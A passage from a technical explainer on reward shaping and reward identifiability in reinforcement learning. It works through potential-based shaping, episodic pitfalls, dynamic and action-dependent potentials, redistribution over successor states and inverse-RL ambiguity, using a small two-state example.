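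The paper also compares shaping with gauge transformations in physics. In classical mechanics, the path of a system depends on the total over time of a quantity called the Lagrangian. Adding the time derivative of a function to the Lagrangian changes this total by the same amount for every path with the same endpoints, so the system still follows the same path. The reward corresponds to the Lagrangian and the return to the total. The analogy suggests potentials that change over time, which Devlin and Kudenko had already introduced in 2012. The analogy is imperfect because classical mechanics is deterministic and uses continuous time.

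### A test for whether a term is potential-based

*Calculus on MDPs* offers a local test that avoids comparing the returns of all infinite trajectories. It uses "diamonds", which are pairs of two-step routes with the same start and end. The curl of F on a diamond is the discounted total of F along one route minus that along the other. If F is potential-based, the curl is zero on every diamond.

Here is the test applied to two additions to the example: the shaping term from the deliberately bad potential, with Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −5, and the bonus of 0.5 for moving from A to B. Every route finishes in the end state, where both additions are zero.

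| Start | Route | Total from the bad potential | Total from the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | take, then stay | −1 | 0 |
| A | wait (to end), then stay | −1 | 0 |
| A | wait (to B), then collect | −5.5 + 0.9 × 5 = −1 | 0.5 |
| B | collect, then stay | 5 | 0 |
| B | return, then take | 5.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 5 | 0 |

The bad potential passes the test because all the routes from A have the same total, as do all the routes from B. The bonus fails because the totals of the routes from A differ by 0.5, which is the value of Δ from the proof. Δ is always the curl of a diamond, in which the agent takes the direct route and then stays in s₀ for one step.

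A curl of zero proves that F is potential-based only if the graph has enough diamonds. The paper's condition is that any two transitions out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later. The example meets this condition because every state has a transition to the end state. The proof fills the space between two infinite trajectories with diamonds. The differences along the inner transitions cancel, and discounting shrinks what is left at the far edge to zero.

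Without the condition, the test can miss a harmful addition. Suppose one action leads to a goal on the left and another to a goal on the right, and the agent stays forever in whichever goal it reaches. The two routes never meet, so the test does not compare them. A bonus for entering the left goal passes, even though it can change which goal the agent should choose.

### If the designer knows something about the dynamics

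The 1999 theorem allows any transition function, including absurd ones. For example, a designer working on a grid might not know where the walls are but still know that the agent can't jump from one corner to the other. The environment in which F does harm might depend on such a jump, in which case the theorem doesn't settle whether F is safe on grids.

*Calculus on MDPs* shows that this kind of knowledge often makes no difference. Suppose the designer knows which transitions are possible but nothing about their probabilities. The paper requires the graph of possible transitions to have "distinguishing actions", meaning that whenever two different states can follow s, there are two different actions, one that can lead to the first state and one that can lead to the second. Under this condition, potential shaping with a bounded potential is still the only addition that is safe for every reward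 and all dynamics consistent with the graph. The proof takes two trajectories from the same state and chooses dynamics that let the agent follow either one with certainty. A safe F must leave the agent indifferent between them, so F is conservative.

The condition can fail when chance alone decides what happens. For example, a game might begin with the agent drawing a card as its only available action, and never return to the draw. A bonus for drawing an ace is not potential-based, but it is safe for every deck because no decision can affect it. *Calculus on MDPs* leaves open whether a weaker condition than distinguishing actions would rule out everything except shaping.

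The example with A and B has distinguishing actions. From A, the agent can reach B by waiting and the end state by taking, and from B it can reach A by returning and the end state by collecting. A designer who knows the five possible transitions, but not how often waiting leads to B, can therefore freely choose only two numbers, Φ(A) and Φ(B), which determine all five additions. If the designer learns that waiting leads to B with probability 0.8, they can also choose a third number, because they can raise the reward for one outcome of waiting and lower it for the other while keeping the average the same.

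## When does potential shaping stop protecting the optimal policy?

After n steps of a trajectory, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy only if γⁿΦ(sₙ) approaches zero or is the same whatever the agent does. This term always approaches zero in an endless process with finitely many states and a fixed potential. However, most training uses episodes that end, and the term may not approach zero before they do.

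### The potential at the end of an episode

Suppose the end state in the example has a potential of 10, A and B have a potential of 0, and the training program stops as soon as the agent reaches the end. Every step into the end state then earns an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9. Taking is worth 1 + 9 = 10 and collecting is worth 2 + 9 = 11, so waiting is worth 0.72 × 11 + 0.2 × 9 = 9.72. The optimal action in A changes from "wait" to "take" because the agent gets the extra 9 either way, but if it waits, the 9 usually comes a step later and is discounted.

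The optimal policy changes once Φ(end) exceeds about 6.1. A negative potential has the opposite effect. With Φ(end) = −10, collecting is worth 2 − 9 = −7, so the optimal policy is to keep going round the loop to put off the penalty.

The 1999 theorem still holds, because it treats the end state as one that continues forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in an end state with potential 10 would receive 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 on every step, for a discounted total of −10. Discounted by one more step, this is −9, which cancels the extra reward for arriving. A program that stops the episode at the end state leaves out these negative rewards. If Φ(end) = 0, they are all zero, so leaving them out changes nothing.

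*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with potential 0, the first goal yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the zero-reward goal whenever γ is above 10/99.

Leaving out the shaping reward on the last transition, as Grześ suggested in a 2010 thesis, can change the optimal policy because the potential of the state just before the end then never cancels. With the deliberately bad potential from earlier, Φ(A) = 1 and Φ(B) = −5, omitting the shaping rewards on transitions into the end state makes taking worth 1 and waiting only about 0.50.

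Setting the potential to zero at the end gives the shaping rewards the same discounted sum on every trajectory from a given state. This may look odd to a designer whose potential rises towards the goal, since the last step takes away all the credit the agent has built up. With Φ(A) = 1.44 and Φ(B) = 2, the agent gains 0.36 on reaching B and loses 2 on collecting. The discounted sum is −1.44, which equals −Φ(A), as it does for any trajectory from A.

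Without discounting, the condition is weaker. If every policy eventually finishes the episode, all end states can share any potential C, because that potential then adds the same C to every episode's return.

The R-max algorithm needs a potential that isn't always zero where its planned trajectories end. R-max learns a model of the environment and plans with it, treating any state it hasn't tried often enough as an end state with the highest possible value. Grześ points out that if these unknown states all had zero potential, shaping would not affect R-max's exploration. The algorithm stays optimistic with any non-negative potential at these states. Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had required a potential at least as high as the optimal value, but Grześ traces this requirement to a term they added by mistake.

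### Adding a constant to every step

Adding 1 to every reward before the end makes "take" worth 2 and "collect" worth 3. But the best policy is now to wait in A and return from B, which earns 1 per step until the episode ends by chance. The values of this policy satisfy V(A) = 1 + 0.72 × V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × V(A), which gives about 4.89 in A and 5.40 in B.

Subtracting 1 from every reward makes taking optimal instead, because taking is then worth 0 and waiting is worth −1 + 0.72 × 1 = −0.28.

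A potential of −10 made adding 1 safe in a never-ending process, but the end state of an episode must have potential 0. If A and B have potential −10, the shaping reward is 1 for a step between them but 10 for a step into the end state. That 10 is the value of receiving 1 per step forever, so the agent loses none of the added reward by finishing. With this larger final reward, taking is worth 11 and waiting 11.44, which restores the original gap of 0.44.

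### Time limits

A time limit ends the episode wherever the agent is. Suppose each episode of the example stops after two steps, and Φ(A) = 3 while the other potentials are 0. An agent that reaches B has one step left. Collecting gives 2, but returning to A gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the episode stops before the agent has to leave A and lose this gain.

Grześ's remedy sets the potential to zero in the state where a trajectory stops, though that state can keep its usual potential in other trajectories. Returning is then worth 0, as it should be. The guarantee covers only the time-limited task, whose best policy may differ from that of the unlimited task. For example, with a limit of one step, taking is best even without shaping.

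Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, note that limited computing power usually forces reinforcement learning to use a finite horizon, and that this biases potential shaping. The bias shrinks as the horizon grows. At γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the remaining bias is about 0.5% of the final state's potential. But a long horizon doesn't remove the bias from real end states that the agent can reach early.

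### Potentials without a bound

Shaping can also change the optimal policy when there are infinitely many states, because the potential can grow as fast as the discount shrinks it. In an example with states 0, 1, 2 and so on, the agent can either stay put or move up by one, and Φ(n) = (10/9)ⁿ with γ = 0.9. Moving up earns a shaping reward of exactly 0. Staying in state 0 earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 per step, for a discounted total of −1. Shaping therefore raises the return from moving up forever by 1 relative to staying in state 0, so if staying was originally better by 0.5, moving up becomes better.

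A bound on Φ rules this out. A potential that the designer keeps revising during training may lack one even with finitely many states.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to revise a potential as they or the agent learn more. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the added reward has the form

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

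where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ the time at which it arrived in s′. The terms cancel as before, and every trajectory's return falls by Φ(s₀, t₀). At time t, all the Q-values in a state fall by the same Φ(s, t), so the best action is the same.

Potential shaping protects the optimal policy only if the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same as the potential credited when it arrived. Suppose B has a potential of 2 when the agent arrives, and the designer lowers it to 0 before the agent leaves. If the new value is used on departure, the agent keeps a bonus of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for every move from A to B, enough to make the loop the optimal policy.

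Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem in a maze with potentials that never settled. The best route took 41 steps, each step gave a reward of −1, and the goal gave 100. Some agents received a random potential between 0 and 50 each time they entered a state. Others received one between 0 and their current distance from the goal, which tended to draw them away from it. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, both groups learned the 41-step route, although more slowly than agents without shaping. This result contradicts an earlier author's argument that the potential must settle before the agent's learning can.

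Bahrpeyma qualifies the guarantee for algorithms that store past transitions and learn from them repeatedly. If a program recomputes the arrival term of a stored transition with a newer potential but keeps the old departure term, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both with the current potential gives ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but only until the potential changes again. The learner therefore faces a series of differently shaped problems, and the theorem does not establish whether it will converge.

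Whether shaping protects the optimal policy also depends on what information the potential uses. If Φ depends only on the state and the time, we can treat the pair as a larger state and apply the usual theory. If it depends on the agent's own value estimates or current policy, Bahrpeyma argues that the shaped problem is a Markov decision process only when its state includes them too. A result about that larger process does not by itself show that the original environment's optimal policies remain optimal. The shaping terms still telescope along each trajectory, however Φ is computed, but it is less clear which problem the agent is solving, since its reward now depends on its own learning.

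### Several agents

In a game with several players, Lu and colleagues give each player i its own potential and add

Fᵢ = γΦᵢ(s′) − Φᵢ(s)

to that player's reward, with Φᵢ = 0 in terminal states. They prove that the Nash equilibria stay the same. One way to see why is to fix the policies of all the players except one. The remaining player then faces an ordinary Markov decision process, with the others' choices as part of the dynamics, and shaping preserves its best responses under any dynamics. Since this is true of each player, the equilibria don't change either.

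Shaping may still change which equilibrium the players reach. Devlin and Kudenko used a two-agent game in which the first agent's opening move leads either to a safe payoff of 5 or to a state where the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, pairs learned to collect the 10 less than a tenth of the time. With random potentials they did so more often, even when the potentials favoured the state with the −10. No pair settled on mismatching, which is not an equilibrium because the first agent could choose the safe payoff instead.

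In that experiment, play returned to the start, so an agent leaving the bad state lost the potential it had gained by entering. Grześ analysed almost the same game but stopped it after two steps. A large enough potential on the bad state then makes going there a new Nash equilibrium. The potential of the final state must therefore be zero in games, as it must be for a single agent.

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) proves that potential shaping also leaves the Pareto front unchanged when an agent has several objectives, each with its own reward. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

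### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice is often about actions, such as "go right", and a potential that depends only on the state can't express this directly. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended shaping to potentials over pairs of states and actions:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action that the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but what remains now depends on the first action:

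Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

In the example, let Φ(A, wait) = 1 and let every other potential be 0. The Q-value of waiting falls from 1.44 to 0.44 while the Q-value of taking stays at 1, so an agent that picks the action with the largest Q′ will take instead of wait.

The remedy is to choose the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which restores the original comparison of 1.44 with 1. The guarantee therefore holds only when the agent chooses actions this way. An agent that simply maximises the shaped reward can choose the wrong action.

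### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

It may be hard to think of a suitable potential even if it can depend on actions. In 2015, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed letting the agent learn one from any advice that takes the form of a reward. While it learns its main Q-values, the agent also learns a second value function Φ, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. Once Φ has settled, it satisfies

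Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

Rearranging this shows that the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice on average. The agent uses its successive estimates of Φ as a time-varying potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues concluded that only the initial potential Φ₀ had to be added back when choosing actions. If Φ₀ was zero everywhere, no correction would be needed.

In a test on a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, the advice assigned a value of 1 to every move right or down. Agents that received this advice as a plain extra reward got worse over time, because they found a loop that kept giving them the reward. Agents that used a potential learned from the advice reached the goal sooner than agents without advice.

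Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) that the guarantee was wrong. Adding back Φ₀ is correct only for the agent's first action. At a later time t, the shaped Q-values differ from the original ones by the current potential Φₜ, which is no longer zero.

The example shows the error if the advice gives a reward of 1 for taking. Φ(A, take) settles at −1, while the potentials of "wait" and "collect" stay at 0. The shaped Q-value of taking is then 1 − (−1) = 2, against 1.44 for waiting. Adding back the initial potential of 0 leaves the value of taking at 2, so the agent takes. Adding the current potential of −1 instead gives 1, so the agent waits. The method's aim also gave reason to suspect the mistake. If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, the agent is in effect maximising the task reward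 plus the advice, and by the 1999 theorem, arbitrary additions like this can change the optimal policy.

Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the flaw on a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method failed to settle on the shortest route, and more exploration did not help. Agents that added back Φₜ found the shortest route, but they learned more slowly than an unshaped agent even when the advice was good.

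Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), does not change the reward at all. The agent learns its Q-values from the task reward alone, learns Φ separately, and chooses the action with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, after which the advice has no influence. PIES found the shortest route despite the bad advice. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast ξ fell based on the quality of the advice. On the small grid, it fell over 5 episodes for bad advice and 50 for good advice. Someone who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't choose the speed this way.

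### Corrections based on the agent's own estimates

Similar problems arise with exploration bonuses, known as intrinsic motivation, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such bonuses into a potential-based form called PBIM. In effect, the agent keeps its bonuses until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts them all. Because of discounting, the amount subtracted grows with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 1 on the first of 1,000 steps requires subtracting about 23,000 on the last.

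In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) allow the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions, as long as it never changes which actions are best. In the example, a bonus of 1 for moving from A to B makes the loop optimal by a small margin. If the designer also subtracts 0.02 from the reward for returning, returning is worth 1.996 and collecting is worth 2, so the original policy is optimal again. The agent keeps almost the whole bonus, and the added reward is not potential-based.

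Their method, ADOPS, makes such corrections automatically. The agent keeps separate estimates of the values that come from the task reward (V_E and Q_E) and from the bonus (V_I). For each transition with bonus F, it calculates

m = V_E(s) − Q_E(s, a) + V_I(s) − γV_I(s′) − F

This is the amount by which the action, bonuses included, falls short of the state's total value. The correction depends on how good the action is for the task:

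- If Q_E(s, a) is below V_E(s), ADOPS adds min(0, m − ε), where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus just enough to keep the action worse than the state's total value.
- Otherwise, ADOPS adds max(0, m), which raises the bonus if the action would otherwise fall short.

The 1999 theorem doesn't rule this out, because the correction uses value estimates, which depend on the task reward and the dynamics. The proof assumes that these estimates are accurate and that the learning algorithm settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing one action in one state gives another policy that the learner would prefer under any mixture of the two.

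Forbes and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are very rare. Their baseline was random network distillation (RND), an uncorrected novelty bonus. They ran most methods 20 times. PBIM never earned any points from the game, which they attribute to the exploding repayment. They also ran two versions of a variant that repays each bonus after one step, 10 times each, and both scored significantly below RND (p = 0.009 and p = 0.031). PIES did well at first, but its score dropped as the weight on the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered.

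All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than RND and significantly higher than PIES (p below 0.0001 in each case). The best version phases the correction in gradually because the value estimates are poor early in training, and it is the only one for which the paper reports a significant advantage over RND (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence from a single game, and the result for PBIM comes from one run of each of its two versions.

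## Does it matter whether reward depends on the state, the action or the next state?

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, so it generally makes the reward depend on the next state s′. Many papers define reward in a way that rules this out. According to Skalse and Abate, Ng and Russell's 2000 paper introduced inverse reinforcement learning with rewards of the form R(s), which depend only on the current state. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) used R(s, a), which can also depend on the action. R(s) is a special case of R(s, a), which is a special case of R(s, a, s′).

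In a single environment with known dynamics, R(s, a) can represent any objective that R(s, a, s′) can. However, the choice of form greatly affects how many rewards count as equivalent.

### Averaging over the next state

For any reward R(s, a, s′), let R̄(s, a) be its average over the next states, weighted by their probabilities:

R̄(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′)], with s′ drawn from τ(· | s, a)

Replacing R with R̄ leaves the value of every policy unchanged. The Q-values of a policy π satisfy Q^π(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV^π(s′)] = R̄(s, a) + γE[V^π(s′)], so R affects this equation only through R̄. Since the equation has only one solution, R and R̄ give the same Q-values, and hence the same values and expected returns.

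Cao and colleagues conclude that for a fixed environment, letting the reward depend on s′ "adds no generality". *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) agrees but notes that it is useful in practice when the designer does not know the transition probabilities. In the example, a designer can offer a reward of 2 for reaching B without knowing how often waiting leads there. To write the same incentive as a reward for waiting, the designer would need to know that waiting leads to B with probability 0.8, and multiply 2 by 0.8 to get 1.6.

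### Redistribution over successor states

Since only the average matters, we can move reward from one possible next state to another. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution over successor states if

E[R₁(s, a, s′)] = E[R₂(s, a, s′)] for every state s and action a

Skalse and colleagues introduced this transformation under the name "S′-redistribution".

In the example, waiting in A gives a reward of 0 whatever happens next. Suppose we add 1 to the reward for waiting and reaching B, and subtract 4 from the reward for waiting and ending the episode. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, and the Q-value of waiting is still

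0.8 × (1 + 0.9 × 2) + 0.2 × (−4) = 1.44

No potential could produce this change, because subtracting 4 when waiting ends the episode would require Φ(A) = 4, which would also subtract 4 from the reward for taking. The change is safe for any original reward, but only because waiting leads to B with probability 0.8, so it may not be safe under other dynamics.

Redistribution can reverse the ranking of individual trajectories. Suppose we make the opposite change, subtracting 1 when the agent reaches B and adding 4 when the episode ends instead. An agent that waits, reaches B and collects then has a return of 0.8 instead of 1.8, while an agent that waits and is unlucky gets 4 instead of 0. Taking still gives 1, so the unlucky outcome goes from worst to best of the three. But waiting is still worth 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.44 on average.

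This matters to anyone who learns a reward by asking people which of two trajectories is better, because their answers can distinguish between rewards that give every policy the same expected return. Skalse and colleagues point out that Q-values and the returns of whole episodes contain complementary information. Redistribution changes episode returns but not Q-values, while potential shaping changes Q-values but in some cases leaves episode returns the same.

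Similarly, when the reward for a given transition is random, only its mean affects expected returns, so changing its distribution without changing the mean leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Either this change or redistribution might still affect the behavior of an agent that cares about risk as well as the average return.

### Transitions that never happen

A transition with probability zero has no weight in the average, so it can carry any reward. For example, if an action in state A always ends the episode, the reward for taking that action and arriving in state B could be a million without changing which policies are optimal.

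The example has two decision states, two actions in each and three possible values of s′, which makes 12 rewards (leaving aside the end state). Only five of these transitions can occur, so the other seven rewards can take any value. Waiting has two possible outcomes, and the amount of reward moved between them is one more degree of freedom.

This freedom does not extend to possible transitions that a good agent avoids. The optimal policy in the example never returns from B to A. But if returning gave a reward of 1 instead of 0, it would be worth at least 1 + 0.9 × 1.44 = 2.296, and the agent should return instead of collecting.

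### What Q-values reveal about the reward

Suppose someone knows the environment, a policy π and all of its Q-values. Skalse and colleagues prove that this information determines the reward up to redistribution over successor states, and no further. The proof rearranges the equation for the Q-values:

E[R(s, a, s′)] = Q^π(s, a) − γE[Q^π(s′, a′)]

Here π chooses the next action a′. Everything on the right is known, so the Q-values determine the average reward for every state and action. Conversely, the average rewards determine the Q-values, because the equation has only one solution. Two rewards therefore have the same Q-values exactly when they have the same averages, which is the definition of redistribution.

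The same result holds for the optimal Q-values, since they are the Q-values of an optimal policy. We can check it in the example using Q⋆ from the original table:

| Action | Q⋆ | 0.9 × expected V⋆ of next state | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wait | 1.44 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 | 0 |
| collect | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| return | 1.296 | 0.9 × 1.44 = 1.296 | 0 |

The last column recovers the original rewards, but it can't show whether waiting always gives 0, or gives 1 for reaching B and −4 for ending the episode.

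### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

If rewards have the form R(s, a), they can't be redistributed between next states because they don't depend on the next state. Two such rewards with the same average over next states for every state and action are identical, so Q-values determine the reward uniquely.

If the reward can't depend on the next state, most potential shaping is also ruled out when it has to be safe under all dynamics. The term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) must be the same for every s′, so every state must have the same potential k, and shaping only adds the constant (γ − 1)k to every reward. The two transformations that are safe in every environment, positive scaling and potential shaping, therefore reduce to positive scaling and adding a constant. In a task that ends, shaping can't add even a constant, because the end state must have potential 0 and so every other state must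 too.

A designer who knows more about the environment regains some of the freedom. The table below shows how many numbers the designer in the example can choose freely when adding a term that is safe for any original reward. It counts only rewards for the five possible transitions.

| What the designer knows | With R(s, a, s′) | With R(s, a) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the dynamics | 2 | 0 |
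| Which transitions are possible | 2 | 1 |
| Also that waiting leads to B with probability 0.8 | 3 | 2 |

In the middle row, waiting is the only action with more than one possible next state. Its shaping term must be the same whether it leads to B or the end state, so Φ(B) must be 0, but Φ(A) can be anything. For example, the designer can subtract 1 from the reward for each action in A and add 0.9 to the reward for returning.

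In the last row, the designer can use any potential. Skalse and colleagues had noted that every shaping term fits the form R(s, a) if the environment is deterministic, because the action then determines the next state. Skalse and Abate show that something similar works when the next state is random. The designer first applies ordinary shaping, which makes the reward depend on s′, and then uses redistribution to replace it with its average:

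R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Shaping and redistribution can each take the reward out of the form R(s, a), but together they keep it in that form. We would miss most of these changes if we looked separately for shapings and redistributions that preserve the form on their own. For example, with the deliberately bad potential from earlier, averaging replaces the two shaped rewards for waiting with a single reward of −4.6.

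Cao and colleagues show that averaged shaping accounts for all the remaining ambiguity if the agent receives a bonus for the randomness, or entropy, of its choices. Let λ be the weight on this bonus. For any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v of the state, they prove that exactly one reward makes π optimal and v its value function:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

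Behaviour therefore leaves one number per state undetermined. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk values, but a policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities because those in each state sum to 1. Setting v to zero and λ to 1 gives the reward mentioned at the start, which is the logarithm of the agent's choice probabilities. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general spaces of states and actions, where rewards can also change on events that have probability zero under the optimal policy.

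Economists who study such models often remove this ambiguity by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) gives the example of a bus maintenance model in which the known action is replacing the engine. In our example, suppose an observer knows that waiting and returning both give 0. Averaged shaping must then leave these rewards unchanged, so Φ(A) = 0.72 × Φ(B) and Φ(B) = 0.9 × Φ(A). Both equations hold only if Φ(A) and Φ(B) are 0. An observer who also knew λ could therefore recover the rewards of 1 and 2 exactly from the choice probabilities of an agent with an entropy bonus.

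### Rewards that depend only on the state

The form R(s) is more restrictive. It can't express the example as it stands, because taking and waiting in A have different rewards. Skalse and colleagues note that adding states solves this. In the modified example, taking leads to a new state T, collecting leads to a new state C, and both then lead to the end. The agent receives these rewards one step later, so they must be divided by the discount factor, 0.9. Setting R(T) = 1.11 and R(C) = 2.22 (rounded), with 0 in A and B, reproduces all the original Q-values.

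Someone inferring a reward can't always add states like this, and assuming the wrong form for the reward can give a misleading answer. Suppose an observer of the original example assumes that rewards depend only on the state. If the reward is −1 for being in A and 1 for being in B, waiting in A is worth −1 + 0.72 × 1 = −0.28, while taking is worth −1. In B, collecting is worth 1 and returning is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−0.28) = 0.748. Waiting in A and collecting in B are still optimal, so this reward explains the policy. But it suggests that the agent is penalized for being in A and rewarded for being in B, when its actual rewards come only from taking and collecting.

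If the assumption is correct, however, it can reduce the ambiguity. Redistribution is again impossible, and the values of a known policy determine the reward without the Q-values. Averaged shaping, which adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), is allowed only if the agent's choice of action in a state doesn't affect the expected potential of the next state.

The version of the example with T and C still allows some shaping. Let Φ(B) = 1, Φ(T) = 0.8 and every other potential be 0. From A, the expected next potential is 0.8 for taking and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for waiting. From B, it is 0 for both actions. The new rewards are 0.72 in A, −1 in B, 0.31 in T and 2.22 in C. Taking is still worth 1 and waiting 1.44. Φ(A) and Φ(B) can have any values, as long as Φ(T) = 0.8 × Φ(B) and Φ(C) = Φ(A). Two numbers are free, just as with R(s, a), so moving the rewards into extra states has not reduced the ambiguity.

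Cao and colleagues determine when a state-only reward is unique up to a constant, again for agents with an entropy bonus. In a deterministic environment, two states must have the same potential if the agent can choose between them in one step. If chains of such pairs connect all the states, all the potentials must be equal, so only a constant can be added to the reward. The same test works in a random environment if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent transition probabilities equals the number of possible next states.

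An environment that alternates between day and night fails this test. The agent never chooses between a day state and a night state, so the two groups can have different potentials. With γ = 0.9, we could add 0.9 to the reward in every day state and subtract 1 in every night state. Over a day and the following night, the discounted change is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, so the agent's behaviour stays the same.

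The form of the reward is crucial for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017. It trains a classifier to tell an expert's transitions from those of a learning agent, using a score of the form

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to learn the true reward while h absorbs any potential shaping. Kang proves that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, under four conditions: the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, one-step choices link all the states, and training reaches its exact optimum. If g may also depend on the action, the method can't separate the reward from shaping, because for any h there is some g that fits the expert equally well. Random transitions cause a further problem because the score should equal the logarithm of the probability that the expert chooses the action. That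 probability doesn't depend on where the action happens to lead, but the term γh(s′) generally does.

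## In one known environment, which rewards share their optimal policies?

Positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over successor states all preserve the optimal policies in a known environment, but other changes to the reward can preserve them too. In the example, lowering the reward for taking from 1 to −1 leaves waiting and collecting optimal. It widens the gap between waiting and taking from 0.44 to 2.44, while the gap between collecting and returning stays at 0.704. No combination of the three transformations could produce this change, because shaping and redistribution leave both gaps the same and scaling multiplies them by the same factor.

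Skalse and colleagues give a condition that covers every case. Fix the transition function and the discount factor, and let R₁ and R₂ be any two rewards. They have the same optimal policies exactly when some function ψ of the state satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality if a is optimal in s under R₁ and strict inequality if it is not. A change from R₁ to any such R₂ is an optimality-preserving transformation. The condition uses nothing about R₁ except which actions are optimal, so the sizes of the original rewards are irrelevant.

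### Proof in both directions

Suppose first that a suitable ψ exists. In every state, at least one action is optimal under R₁, so at least one action reaches equality and none exceeds it. Therefore

ψ(s) = max over a of E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)]

This is the Bellman optimality equation for R₂. It has only one solution, so ψ is the optimal value function of R₂, and the expression inside the maximum is the optimal Q-value. An action is optimal under R₂ when its Q-value equals the value of the state, and this holds for exactly the actions that are optimal under R₁.

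For the other direction, suppose R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, and let ψ be the optimal value function of R₂. The left-hand side of the condition is then the optimal Q-value of a under R₂. It never exceeds ψ(s) and equals ψ(s) only for actions optimal under R₂, which by assumption are the optimal actions under R₁.

The proof is short because Skalse and colleagues designed the condition to match the Bellman equation. The condition lets us pick any ψ first and then find rewards to go with it, without solving for the values of R₂. One might still object that it only restates the claim that the optimal actions agree.

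### A recipe for equivalent rewards

Let g(s, a) be the gap of an action, meaning the amount by which it falls short of the best action in its state. This is the optimal advantage with the sign reversed. Writing the gap into the condition turns the inequality into an equation:

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)] − g(s, a)

We can build a reward with the same optimal policies as R₁ by choosing any values for ψ, setting the gap to zero for R₁'s optimal actions, and choosing any positive gap for each other action. The equation then gives the average reward for every state and action. In an absorbing end state, ψ must be 0 because the reward there is always 0.

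For the example, let ψ(A) = 10 and ψ(B) = 0, and let both non-optimal actions have a gap of 1.

| Action | ψ of current state | 0.9 × expected ψ of next state | Gap | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| take | 10 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| collect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| return | 0 | 9 | 1 | −10 |

Under these rewards, collecting gives nothing, although it originally gave the largest reward, and both actions in A give high rewards. The optimal policy is still to wait in A and collect in B, because waiting is worth 10 and taking is worth 9, while collecting is worth 0 and returning is worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 = −1. The 10 for waiting is an average over its possible outcomes, so the designer could instead give 12.5 for reaching B and 0 when the episode ends.

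Of the transformations from earlier sections, scaling by c multiplies both ψ and the gaps by c, shaping subtracts Φ from ψ and leaves the gaps unchanged, and redistribution changes neither. The full characterisation also allows each positive gap to change separately.

If two rewards with value functions ψ₁ and ψ₂ have the same gaps everywhere, the gaps cancel when we subtract the first reward's equation from the second's. The second average reward minus the first is then γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where Φ = ψ₁ − ψ₂. The rewards therefore differ by potential shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove this for the advantages of any fixed policy as well as for optimal advantages.

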